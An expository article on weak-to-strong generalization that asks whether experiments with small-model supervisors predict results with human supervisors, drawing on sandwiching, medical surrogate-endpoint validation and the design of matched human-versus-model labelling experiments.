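# Testing whether small-model supervision results predict results with human supervisors

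## Why small models stand in for human supervisors

Weak-to-strong generalization is a topic in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It concerns a capable model that learns from a less capable supervisor. People ultimately worry about human supervisors, who have to judge the work of a system that does that work better than they can. The founding experiments used a small language model as the supervisor instead, largely because it is cheap and fast. The researchers' conclusions about which training methods work depend on this substitution.

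Companies train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the assistant is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method needs raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. If the assistant writes a million lines of intricate code, a rater cannot reliably tell whether it follows the instructions or is safe to run. The rater will still pick an answer, and some picks will be wrong, probably because raters tend to favor bad work that looks good. A model trained on those picks might learn what the raters wanted, but it might equally learn their mistakes.

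### The experiment with a small supervisor

In 2023 nobody had a model broadly better than its human raters, so nobody could directly study how humans would supervise one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and an ordinary large model in place of the superhuman model. The models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data and spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute, so the gap between supervisor and student could be as wide as the gap between a GPT-2-level model and GPT-4.

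1. Split a dataset with known answers in half. Fine-tune a small model (that is, train an already trained model further on a narrow task) on the correct answers in one half. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label the other half, which it has not seen. Some of its labels will be wrong.
3. Fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling: what the large model can do when bad supervision is not holding it back.
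5. Score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on fresh test items, against the correct answers.

The comparison in the last step gives a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

If a supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, its student gets 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has closed 10 points of a 20-point gap, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling despite the errors in the labels. It is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor.

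PGR measures how much of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling the student closes, so a more accurate student can have a lower PGR. In a side experiment on image recognition, AlexNet, an early neural network with 56.6% accuracy, supervised two stronger vision models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 0.42. PGR is also sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap is narrow. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, one point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. The formula also works with a human supervisor's accuracy in place of a model's.

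PGR could plausibly stay at zero, because a student that fits its labels perfectly reproduces its supervisor, errors included. Burns and colleagues expect plain fine-tuning on unlimited data to produce such a student. They hoped pretraining would help the student do better. A large model has already learned a lot about, say, science questions, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. The correct answers may then be easier for it to learn than the small model's particular mistakes.

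### What the small supervisors achieved

The language tasks were 22 standard benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, converted to yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 50%. For chess, the model had to name the best first move in a puzzle. The last task was reward modelling, using comparison data that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On the language tasks, the performance gap recovered (PGR) by plain fine-tuning was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 with the largest students. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, and fell as the student grew. On reward modelling, the closest of the three to what laboratories do with human raters,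 PGR was usually around 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

The team then tried to improve on plain fine-tuning. Their best-known method, the auxiliary confidence loss, lets the student disagree with its supervisor. It trains the student on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's own prediction, after rounding that prediction to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.3 chance of being correct and the student gives it 0.9, which rounds to 1. With a weight of 0.75 on the student's side, the setting for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training then pushes the student towards "yes", whereas plain fine-tuning would have pushed it towards "no". On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students it did slightly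 worse than plain fine-tuning.

Other methods worked better on other tasks. In bootstrapping, the small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises a larger one again, up to the full-sized student. This improved results on chess, helped slightly on language tasks in early trials, and did nothing for reward modelling. For reward modelling, first training the student on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 to PGR. The confidence method does not work on ChatGPT preference data, according to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's public summary of the work. A simpler method, keeping only the labels the supervisor is most confident about, helped when labels were around 60% accurate but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70 to 80%.

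The ranking of the methods changes with the task, the size of the student and the accuracy of the supervisor, even in experiments without human supervisors. This is a problem because a laboratory would want the ranking to carry over to human supervisors. People might reasonably hope that a method that beats plain fine-tuning with a GPT-2-level supervisor also beats it with human raters, though nobody expects a PGR of 0.8 with the model to stay at 0.8 with the raters.

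These results are from 2023 and the models are now old, but the set-up is still used. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps the same steps and formula. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still used PGR as the score to improve, and reported 0.97 on a pair of small open-weights models with methods that AI agents had developed.

### Sandwiching, the version with people

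An older proposal used human supervisors. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who works on risks from advanced AI, suggested picking tasks at which an existing model is better than some people and worse than others, and called this sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the suggestion into a protocol. Non-experts must get the model to do the task well without help from experts or anything the experts have already written. The experts only check the results at the end. Cotra's example was testing whether people with no medical training, and no access to doctors or the medical literature, can get a language model to give only sound medical advice.

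The design has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust their approach until they believe the model is doing the job properly, and then the experts check whether it is. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the inner loop. The aim is a technique that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to check the work of a system that outperforms them all.

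Bowman and colleagues ran a much simpler trial than this. Participants could talk to a chat model but not train it, and existing answer keys stood in for the experts. The tasks were MMLU, a set of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks questions about a story of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for QuALITY, too little to read the whole story. On MMLU, people without the model averaged 57%, the model's best score was 66%, and people who could consult the model averaged 75%, compared with a published estimate of 90% for experts. On QuALITY, the corresponding figures were 49%, 67% and 77%, compared with 93.5% for people without the time limit.

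These results are encouraging, but the sample was tiny, with five participants per task, each answering 100 questions in each condition. The researchers also excluded one person from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, beating the model, and so were not the non-experts the design needs. Excluding them is defensible, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system would. They sometimes accepted false claims from the model with high confidence, having no way to check them.

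Sandwiching differs somewhat from the experiment with small supervisors. In the MMLU and QuALITY sandwiching trial, people used a strong model to reach better judgments, but no student was trained on the results. Burns and colleagues leave the supervisor's judgments unimproved and test whether the student can generalize past their errors. A laboratory could do both by first helping the supervisor and then training a student on the improved labels. The OpenAI team note that their set-up can compare methods of either kind.

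### Taking the person out

Samuel Bowman, who led the sandwiching trial, had also argued in 2022 for running some such experiments without people. In what he called artificial sandwiching, a second language model replaces the non-expert and is restricted so that it cannot do the task alone. For example, a small model might judge a debate in which two more capable models argue for opposing answers to an exam question. Or a model that can read only a short stretch of text might question one that can read the whole document.

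His main reason was time. A sandwiching experiment with people needs a procedure they can follow, several rounds of piloting, and enough participants who each spend perhaps tens of minutes on a single item. That usually takes weeks, whereas two models can run through a new protocol in a few hours. Using models also makes more tasks suitable, because a task only needs some weakened model that fails at it but can still make a real attempt at the supervisor's job. The difference in scale is even larger for weak-to-strong training. The chess experiments used 50,000 puzzles with labels from the small model, while participants in the sandwiching trial answered 100 questions at a time.

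Bowman acknowledged that using small models in place of human supervisors gives researchers no practice in working with people, or with the particular ways a language model's behaviour departs from a person's aims. He also worried that two versions of the same chat model may not have different aims in any interesting sense. If they differ only in ability, the weaker one can easily succeed by asking the stronger one for the answer and believing it. Debate avoids this problem because the researchers instruct or reward one of the debaters to argue for the wrong answer, but that covers only adversarial protocols. Bowman could not say exactly which experiments would still work with a small model as the supervisor, and he planned to keep prioritising the human version.

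One commenter on the proposal thought the interesting part of sandwiching was getting information about what a person wants out of the person and into the model, rather than the gap in ability. In the debate example, the commenter argued, the small judge ends up with better answers, but the large models learn nothing about what the judge is trying to achieve. The commenter suggested giving the small model a hidden goal and testing whether the large model comes to serve it. Another reader suggested using chess, with a strong adviser that sometimes deliberately recommends bad moves. Bowman doubted that learning from a noisy adviser was a problem specific to alignment, and said he mostly wanted a quick way to pilot techniques that researchers could later adapt for humans.

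The objection about goals also applies to weak-to-strong training. The small supervisor there has learned from correct labels, so its errors come from a lack of skill or data. It has no goals that the labels fail to express. This simplification is tolerable for yes-or-no questions with a known answer, because a human supervisor would also just be trying to answer correctly. It is much harder to justify for preference data, where the methods also performed worst.

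### Where the analogy may fail

Burns and colleagues name two main differences between their experiments and humans supervising future models. The first is that human errors may be easy for future models to copy, because these models learn from large amounts of human writing and will be good at predicting what a person would say. Today's large models have had no such training in predicting small models, and the largest students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did. The second difference is pretraining leakage. The large models were probably trained on questions much like the test questions, with answers from competent people, which may make the knowledge unusually easy to draw out.

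Only the first of these distinguishes human supervisors from small models when the student is a present-day model. Leakage comes from the student's own training and inflates the results whoever supplies the labels, so replacing the small model with people would not reveal it.

The worry about copying has some experimental support. The team built several sets of labels with the same error rate, but with the errors placed on random items, on the longest questions, or on the items where the ceiling model was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between the sets. In another test, they appended the supervisor's answer to every question, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 for plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 for the confidence loss. Two supervisors of equal accuracy can therefore produce very different students, and the confidence method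 can lose nearly all of the large lead it had on the original labels. Neither test involved human errors, so they show that the kind of error matters but not which kind people make. In their work on chess, the team caution that puzzles easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa.

As a check, they also proposed having people at the level of third graders supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results are qualitatively similar. They did not specify what would count as similar. To help someone choose between training methods, such an experiment should test whether the methods that help when a small model supervises also help when a person does.

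## What it would mean for small-model results to predict human ones

Similar results with human and small-model supervisors could mean at least five things: people and small models mislabel the same items, students recover the same share of the gap with either supervisor, the same methods beat plain fine-tuning, the methods rank in the same order, or widening the gap between supervisor and student changes results in the same way. These claims support different decisions, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

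### Five claims and what would refute them

A laboratory may want to know which questions its human raters will get wrong so that it can send those questions to specialists. A small model's mistakes are a useful guide only if the raters get the same questions wrong. Researchers can test this without training a student model by having the raters and the small model label the same questions and counting the errors they share. They need to compare that count with the number expected by chance, because accurate supervisors often agree even when their errors are unrelated. If each gets 80% of yes-no questions right, they will agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and both be wrong on 4%. If they are both wrong on no more than 4%, the small model's mistakes do not predict the human ones.

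A laboratory deciding whether non-expert labels are good enough, or whether it must pay for expert ones, needs to forecast PGR, the share of the performance gap a student will close, with human labels. The claim that small-model results predict human ones fails if this PGR clearly differs from the PGR with a small model of the same accuracy. If human errors are easier to copy, as Burns and colleagues suspect, the small-model PGR will be higher than the human one.

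Before paying for a human experiment on a new method, a team wants some evidence that the method will help at all. Small-model results can provide it if there is sign agreement, meaning that a method that beats plain fine-tuning with a small supervisor also beats it with human supervisors. A method that reliably helps with small supervisors and reliably hurts with human ones, or the reverse, would refute this. Sign agreement can hold even when PGR collapses. In the OpenAI test that made copying the supervisor trivial, PGR fell almost to zero for both methods. The confidence loss still beat plain fine-tuning, but by so little that the lead may have no practical value.

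To choose among several methods using small-model results, researchers need the methods to rank in the same order with human supervisors. If two methods swap places when people replace the small model, by more than the variation between repeated runs, that is evidence against such agreement. Two methods can swap even if both beat plain fine-tuning under both supervisors. The new methods can also keep their order while some stop beating plain fine-tuning. For example, if every new method's gain over plain fine-tuning is two points smaller with people, a method that gained one point with the small model now does worse than plain fine-tuning. Researchers can catch this by including plain fine-tuning in the ranking.

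The last claim is about how results change as the gap between supervisor and student widens. Researchers need to know this trend so they can extrapolate, because people supervising future systems may face a wider gap than any experiment can produce today. They also need it to choose practical settings such as the length of training. On reward modelling, student accuracy typically kept rising during training when the gap was small, but with a large gap it often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data. A stopping rule tuned on small supervisors would work for human ones only if accuracy followed the same pattern with human labels.

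The claim would be refuted if PGR rose with student size under a small-model supervisor but fell under a human one, even if the two supervisors gave matching results for one particular student. This is quite possible, because larger students copied the small models' errors less but may well copy people's errors more.

Some of these claims imply others. If every method has the same PGR under both supervisors, and the ceiling does not depend on the method, then the methods must also rank alike and their signs must match. Shared errors imply much less, because any difference between the two sets of labels, even on a few items, could make the methods behave differently.

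### Agreement on items and agreement on methods

Suppose a small model and a group of people label the same 1,000 yes-no items, and each gets 800 right (these numbers are invented). Their errors could overlap heavily (case A) or not at all (case B).

| | Both right | Both wrong | Only the small model wrong | Only the people wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 750 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
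| Case B | 600 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 60% |

Researchers then train the same student on each set of labels with three methods. The ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches these accuracies:

| Method | Case A, small model | Case A, people | Case B, small model | Case B, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 84% | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| Keeping only confident labels | 85% | 86% | 85% | 83% |
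| Confidence loss | 88% | 83% | 88% | 86% |

In case A the supervisors agree on 90% of items, but the confidence loss is the best method with the small model and the worst with people. This could happen if the 50 errors that only people make all have one cause, such as a habit of believing any answer that quotes a statistic, while the 50 that only the small model makes are scattered. The student learns the habit from the people's labels, and the confidence loss strengthens it by training the student towards its own predictions. Keeping only confident labels helps if people feel unsure about the items they get wrong, because it removes the misleading labels.

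In case B, the supervisors have no errors in common and agree less often than they would by chance, yet the methods rank in the same order with both. Perhaps neither set of errors has a pattern that the student can easily learn, so it matters little which items are wrong. PGR still differs, with the confidence loss recovering 0.8 of the gap with the small model and 0.6 with people.

Case A also shows the weakness of testing only plain fine-tuning with human labels, a simple check that many teams might be tempted to run. They would find a PGR of 0.4, exactly as with the small model, and would not learn that the confidence loss does harm.

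### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers make a similar substitution. A cancer trial that measures how long patients live can take many years, so researchers would rather measure an earlier outcome, such as the time until the disease progresses. They call the earlier outcome a surrogate endpoint and the outcome that matters the true endpoint. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) formally defines a surrogate endpoint as one where a test of whether the treatments differ on the surrogate is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint.

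To make the definition checkable, Prentice proposed a criterion. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint, a simple version is:

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

Here f(T | S) is the probability distribution of the true endpoint given the surrogate. The equation means that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, also knowing the treatment does not help predict the true outcome. Suppose two drugs shrink tumours equally well but one damages the heart. Among patients with the same shrinkage, those on the harmful drug die sooner, so tumour shrinkage does not satisfy the equation. The surrogate must also carry some information about the true endpoint.

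In weak-to-strong training, the method is the treatment, the student's result with a small-model supervisor is the surrogate, and its result with human supervisors is the true endpoint. If two methods both reach a PGR of 0.5 with a small model but reach 0.2 and 0.4 with people, the criterion fails, because the small-model result does not reflect a difference between the methods that affects results with people.

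This is a strict requirement, and Prentice was rather pessimistic about how often a surrogate would meet it. He also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. A current guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describes his criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

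The parallel with medicine is also imperfect. A drug may prolong life by slowing tumour growth, so the surrogate can lie on the causal path from the treatment to the true endpoint. A student trained by a small model has no effect on a separate student trained by people, so the small-model result can predict the human result but cannot be part of what causes it.

A later approach, which Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) presented in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, is based on prediction. They asked whether patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the true endpoint, after allowing for the treatment and the trial. This is the individual-level association. They also asked whether the treatment's effect on the surrogate in a trial predicts its effect on the true endpoint in that trial, which is the trial-level association.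 They measured each with R², which runs from 0 (the surrogate does not help the prediction) to 1 (it predicts perfectly).

A measure can be strongly associated with a clinical outcome within patients and still be a poor surrogate for it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) calls it a common misunderstanding that a strong association is enough. Fleming and DeMets write in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that the treatment's effects on the surrogate must reliably predict its effects on the clinical outcome. Buyse and colleagues cite encainide and flecainide, two drugs that American regulators approved because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, but that turned out to be harmful.

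In weak supervision, items are the equivalent of patients, and comparing a method with plain fine-tuning on one task is the equivalent of a trial. Each comparison gives one point on a graph that plots the method's gain under human supervisors against its gain under a small model. Trial-level association is measured across all the points and corresponds to ranking agreement. Labelling 50,000 items instead of 500 locates one point more precisely, but adding another point requires another method or task.

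Buyse and colleagues give an example of how little a single trial can establish about a surrogate. The trial compared a drug with a placebo for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys vision. The surrogate was the change in vision after six months, and the true endpoint was the change after a year. Across patients, the correlation between the two changes was 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.81. But the ratio of the drug's one-year effect to its six-month effect was 1.51, with an interval from −0.46 to 3.49. The trial had enough patients to show that the two changes are correlated, but it left open whether a six-month effect would grow, vanish or reverse by the end of the year.

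The statisticians learned more by treating each of the trial's 36 centres as a small trial. This gave an R² of 0.69 across centres and 0.48 across patients, and they judged both too low for six-month vision to be a reliable surrogate. In advanced ovarian cancer, they judged time to progression to be a reliable surrogate for survival. They had 1,194 patients but only four trials, too few for the method, so they split the two larger trials by centre and obtained 50 units. R² was 0.94 across units and 0.89 across patients.

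Researchers with only a few tasks could do something similar by splitting a benchmark into subjects. The points would be less independent than they look, since the same people and the same small model would supervise every subject. The methods also need to differ in how much they help. If they all add about one point of accuracy, the points on the graph will cluster together, and collecting more labels won't produce a trend. R² also ignores the direction of the relationship. If methods that gained more with a small model lost proportionally more with people, R² would still be 1. Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, the usual measures of ranking agreement, do show direction.

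This approach is still in use. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) reports that two research groups applied it to residual disease, the traces of cancer that remain after treatment, as a surrogate endpoint in multiple myeloma. But a surrogate that worked for past treatments may not work for a new one. Buyse and colleagues call it a "leap of faith" to assume that the old relationship will hold, and they base that assumption mainly on biological knowledge.

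The relationship can also differ between classes of treatment, a problem that *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) addresses. It could plausibly differ between families of training methods too. Filtering, for instance, relies on the supervisor being less confident when it is wrong. Burns and colleagues found that their small models' confidence usually matched their accuracy. If people's confidence is less reliable, small-model results could predict the effect of a new training loss quite well but predict the effect of filtering poorly.

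### Screening out bad methods or choosing the winner

A laboratory could use small-model experiments to discard bad methods and then test the rest with human supervisors. Or it could adopt whichever method did best with the small model and skip the human experiment.

Screening needs only sign agreement, and even that can be imperfect. If a bad method gets through, the laboratory wastes one human experiment and learns that the method doesn't help. Suppose the laboratory has 20 candidate methods, of which 4 would help with human supervisors. If the small-model experiments pass 3 of those 4 and wrongly pass 4 of the other 16, the laboratory runs 7 human experiments instead of 20 and still finds 3 useful methods. Many methods also probably fail for reasons unrelated to the supervisor, for example because they make training unstable or barely change what the student learns.

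Burns and colleagues used linear probing as a quick stand-in for full fine-tuning. It trains only a simple classifier on top of the frozen large model, which is much faster. They first saw benefits from the confidence loss and from bootstrapping with linear probing, and both later helped with full fine-tuning on some tasks. This mildly supports using quick stand-ins to screen methods, though the supervisor at both stages was a small model rather than a human.

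When a small-model screen discards a good method, nobody finds out. The OpenAI team tried several techniques that restrain how closely a student fits its labels, including stronger weight decay and dropout, and found no significant improvement. They noted that their students were bad at imitating the small supervisor anyway, and that such restraints could matter more where a student can fit the labels well. That may be the case with human supervision, so a small-model screen could reject methods that would help with human errors. A laboratory can limit this risk by testing a few of the rejected methods with human supervisors, though this gives up some of the savings.

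The case for using small-model results to choose a method is strongest where human experiments cannot settle the question. Once a model outperforms every expert, nobody has an answer key for scoring the methods, but the laboratory must still train the model. A small-model ranking from tasks with known answers may then be the best evidence available. The task may also influence the result as much as the supervisor does. Even when small models supervised throughout, the methods that helped most differed between language tasks, chess and reward modelling. A proxy experiment on the right task with the right student may therefore already account for much of what determines which method works best. The ranking does not have to be perfect. If the method that ranks first with small models comes second with people, half a point behind, the laboratory's selection regret is the half point it loses by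 choosing that method.

That argument has some force, but picking the method that scores best with small models also magnifies the proxy's faults. The best of many methods probably owes part of its lead to luck and part to features of the small supervisor that people do not share. Repeated runs can reduce the luck, but they cannot reveal the dependence on the supervisor, because every run uses the same one. The problem gets worse as the number of candidates grows, and it could become severe when AI agents search for methods that maximize PGR. A laboratory that uses small models only for screening would at least catch such a method in the human experiment. A laboratory that adopts the small-model winner directly would not test it with human supervisors until it trained the system it meant to deploy.

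## Designing a matched experiment with human and model supervisors

In a matched experiment, people and small models label the same items, and researchers train copies of one student model on each set of labels with every method they want to compare. If the methods then rank differently, researchers can attribute the change to the kind of supervisor only if nothing else differed. But several other things differ by default: a small model gives a probability while a person clicks an answer, the two are rarely equally accurate, and the person can ask a chatbot for help.

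Researchers start by recruiting the human supervisors and then adjust the small model's accuracy to match theirs, because people's accuracy is much harder to change.

### Choosing the tasks

A task needs answers that the researchers trust, and non-experts must do better than chance but clearly worse than the student's ceiling. Labels from people at chance carry no information about which answers are right, and people close to the ceiling leave too small a gap to measure. On a test of 1,000 items, a student at 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is roughly how far its score would move with a fresh set of items. That equals 0.07 in PGR (the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes) when the gap is 20 points, and 0.14 when it is 10.

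*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) includes a task with about the right gap between human and model accuracy. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the task is to pick the one the man wrote. Five annotators hired through the freelancing site Upwork got 60% of 100 test pairs right, while a model trained on correct labels reached about 80%. Telling such posts apart isn't useful for supervising AI systems, but the accuracies suit the experiment.

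*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a task closer to real supervision. It is a collection of worked solutions built for research on overseeing AI, some correct and some containing errors that experts have located or described. The collection covers medical exam questions, graduate-level science, university mathematics, Python programs, and a group of subjects (contract and evidence law, surgery, and the constructed language Lojban) in which experts judged every sentence. A supervisor can mark each solution as correct or flawed. In a harder version, the supervisor must also identify the error, which matters because a supervisor can reject a bad solution for a bad reason. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as several other models at spotting flawed solutions but worse at identifying the flaw.

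Recchia and colleagues report scores for experts and models but not for non-experts, so anyone using their collection for this experiment has to run a pilot. On the medical questions, one clinician had an F1 score of 0.55 and the best model had 0.94. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a judge for finding the correct solutions without accepting flawed ones. Only 62 of the 222 medical solutions are correct, and a judge who called them all correct would score 0.44. The clinician did little better than that, so people with no medical training will probably be close to guessing, in which case the medical set fails the above-chance condition.

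The uneven mix of correct and flawed solutions also makes plain accuracy misleading. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on correct solutions and the accuracy on flawed ones, is safer because guessing scores 50% whatever the mix.

The other problem is size. The datasets for judging whole solutions have between 190 and 1,266 usable samples, and the surgery set has 2,282 sentences, whereas Wen and colleagues trained on 2,048 to 2,560 labels per task. Most of *FindTheFlaws* is therefore better suited to piloting and testing than to training a student.

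Researchers should keep related items together when they divide the data. Burns and colleagues put all items that shared a question in the same half. Otherwise, a student model could be trained on a test question paired with a different solution.

### Recruiting people and keeping chatbots out

The human supervisors must actually be non-experts, so researchers should screen recruits with practice items, using exclusion rules written beforehand. A short screen can only catch extremes. On 20 yes-no items, someone whose true accuracy is 60% has less than a 2% chance of getting 17 or more right, so a score of 17 is a fair reason to suspect expertise or outside help, but researchers can infer very little from a score of 14. Participants should get no feedback after the practice items, unlike those in the sandwiching trial.

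Human supervisors who use chatbots could seriously compromise the human half of the experiment. Suppose unaided people get 62% of questions right and a chatbot gets 95%. If 8% of people pass their questions to the chatbot, the group's accuracy rises to about 65%, and if 30% do, it rises to about 72%. The human and model supervisors could also agree because some of the human labels came from a model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found, in an experiment with 410 annotators, that showing people a language model's suggestions moved their labels strongly towards the model's, even though they were free to reject them.

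Estimates of how often paid annotators use chatbots vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers used them to summarise abstracts on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated around 30% for a similar task on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reported suspected chatbot use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk in the same five-minute survey, run on both platforms in July and August 2025.

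The lower figure for Prolific doesn't show that the problem is becoming less common there. The 2023 task was tedious writing that a chatbot does well, the survey mixed short written answers with multiple choice, and the two teams detected chatbot use differently. The 8% is also only 4 people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. But the difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance, and is a good reason to avoid MTurk.

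Asking participants not to use chatbots takes little effort and seems to help. On Prolific in 2023, a direct request combined with showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. In the 2025 survey, Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among the 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid AI. It is probably better to record copying and pasting than to block it. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Blocking also removes the best evidence of chatbot use, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out, because researchers catch people by their pasted text.

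Outside help is harder to detect in labelling than in most surveys. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted an answer to every open question. An annotator who photographs a question and then clicks "flawed" leaves no such trace. Researchers can ask for a one-sentence reason on every tenth item, so that they can check for pasting. They can also count how often people leave the page, though this produces many false alarms. At the end, they can ask annotators whether they had help and promise that the answer won't affect pay, but they shouldn't rely on the replies, because in 2023 only 11 of the 31 Prolific workers caught by the strictest checks admitted it.

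Nobody yet knows how often people use chatbots for multiple-choice items. In the 2025 surveys, 67.4% of suspected chatbot users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, although current chatbots answer it easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. Cheating could therefore lower the accuracy of the human labels instead of raising it. The most convincing check would be to have a small group label some of the same items on supervised computers and compare their accuracy with the online group's.

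### Matching the supervisors' accuracy

PGR depends on the supervisor's accuracy even when the student's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a student reaches 75% accuracy and the ceiling is 80%. With a supervisor at 60%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. With a supervisor at 70%, it is 5/10, or 0.5. A team that compared a small model at 60% accuracy with people at 70% would conclude that the student learns less well from people, even though the two students are equally accurate.

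The ranking of methods can go wrong in the same way. Burns and colleagues found that keeping only the most confident labels helped only when the labels were poor. If the small model's labels are 60% accurate and the people's are 75% accurate, filtering might help with the model's labels and not the people's simply because the people are more accurate.

To match the human and model supervisors on accuracy, researchers can train several small models, varying their size or the number of correct labels they learn from, and choose one that scores within, say, two percentage points of the people on each task. They should choose after the people have labelled everything, because a pilot of 300 labels has a standard error of nearly three points, larger than the margin itself. They can use correct answers to choose the supervisor, provided that the student never benefits from them.

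Randomly flipping some of a model's labels to lower its accuracy changes the kind of error as well as the amount. To bring a model from 75% down to 65%, researchers must flip 20% of its labels. In every 100 labels, this makes 15 right ones wrong and 5 wrong ones right, so 15 of the resulting 35 errors are random. A student can often average random errors away, so the small model would look like a better supervisor than it is.

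The experiment should match human and model supervisors on the accuracy of the labels the student receives. If three people label each item with 65% accuracy and their errors are independent, the majority label is 72% accurate. People share some mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, and researchers should measure it.

### Using the same items, methods and labels

Researchers should test every method with every supervisor. If they tried only the method that worked best with small-model supervision on human labels, they might learn that it helps, but not whether another method would have helped more. The student, the items, the number of available labels and the number of settings tried per method should all stay the same. Filtering will train on fewer labels than the other methods, which is fair because discarding labels is part of the method. For example, with 2,000 labels and a rule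 that keeps the top 20%, it trains on 400.

Two extra scores help in interpreting the results. The first is the student's score with no training on the task. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that students of much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without that training, which can't be seen from PGR. The second is a separate ceiling for any method that would also improve a student trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues measured this ceiling for the method that first trains the student on the text of the items, so that they didn't credit the method with an improvement unrelated to weak supervision.

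The human and model labels also need the same form. On yes-no tasks, the small models in the original experiments gave probabilities, such as a 0.3 chance that an answer is correct. A person who leans the same way clicks "no", which becomes 0. The target in plain fine-tuning is then 0 instead of 0.3, and the target in the earlier confidence loss example is 0.75 instead of 0.825. These differences may be harmless, but they come from the form of the answer, not from the supervisor. For the main comparison, researchers can round the small model's probabilities to yes or no.

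Filtering labels by confidence requires a measure of how sure the supervisor is of each one. People can rate their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. Researchers can then sort the small model's answers by confidence into five groups, matching the share of items people gave each rating. If people give their top rating to 30% of items, the model's most confident 30% go in the top group. Researchers break ties at random for both supervisors. Filtering uses only the order of confidence, so researchers don't need to turn the ratings into probabilities.

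People's confidence ratings may be a poor guide to their accuracy. Researchers should not use the answer key to correct these ratings, because a method that depends on confidence ought to perform worse if people misjudge theirs. Researchers could also collect several votes per item and treat the split as a probability, but this multiplies the labeling cost and makes the labels more accurate.

### Tuning without correct answers

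Tuning against correct answers, which a real supervisor would lack, can outweigh the differences between methods. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping training when accuracy against the correct answers peaked raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. It also beat stopping based on agreement with held-out weak labels, which a real supervisor could do, by 10 points. They acknowledge that they checked results against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they held out the largest model and about half of the language tasks.

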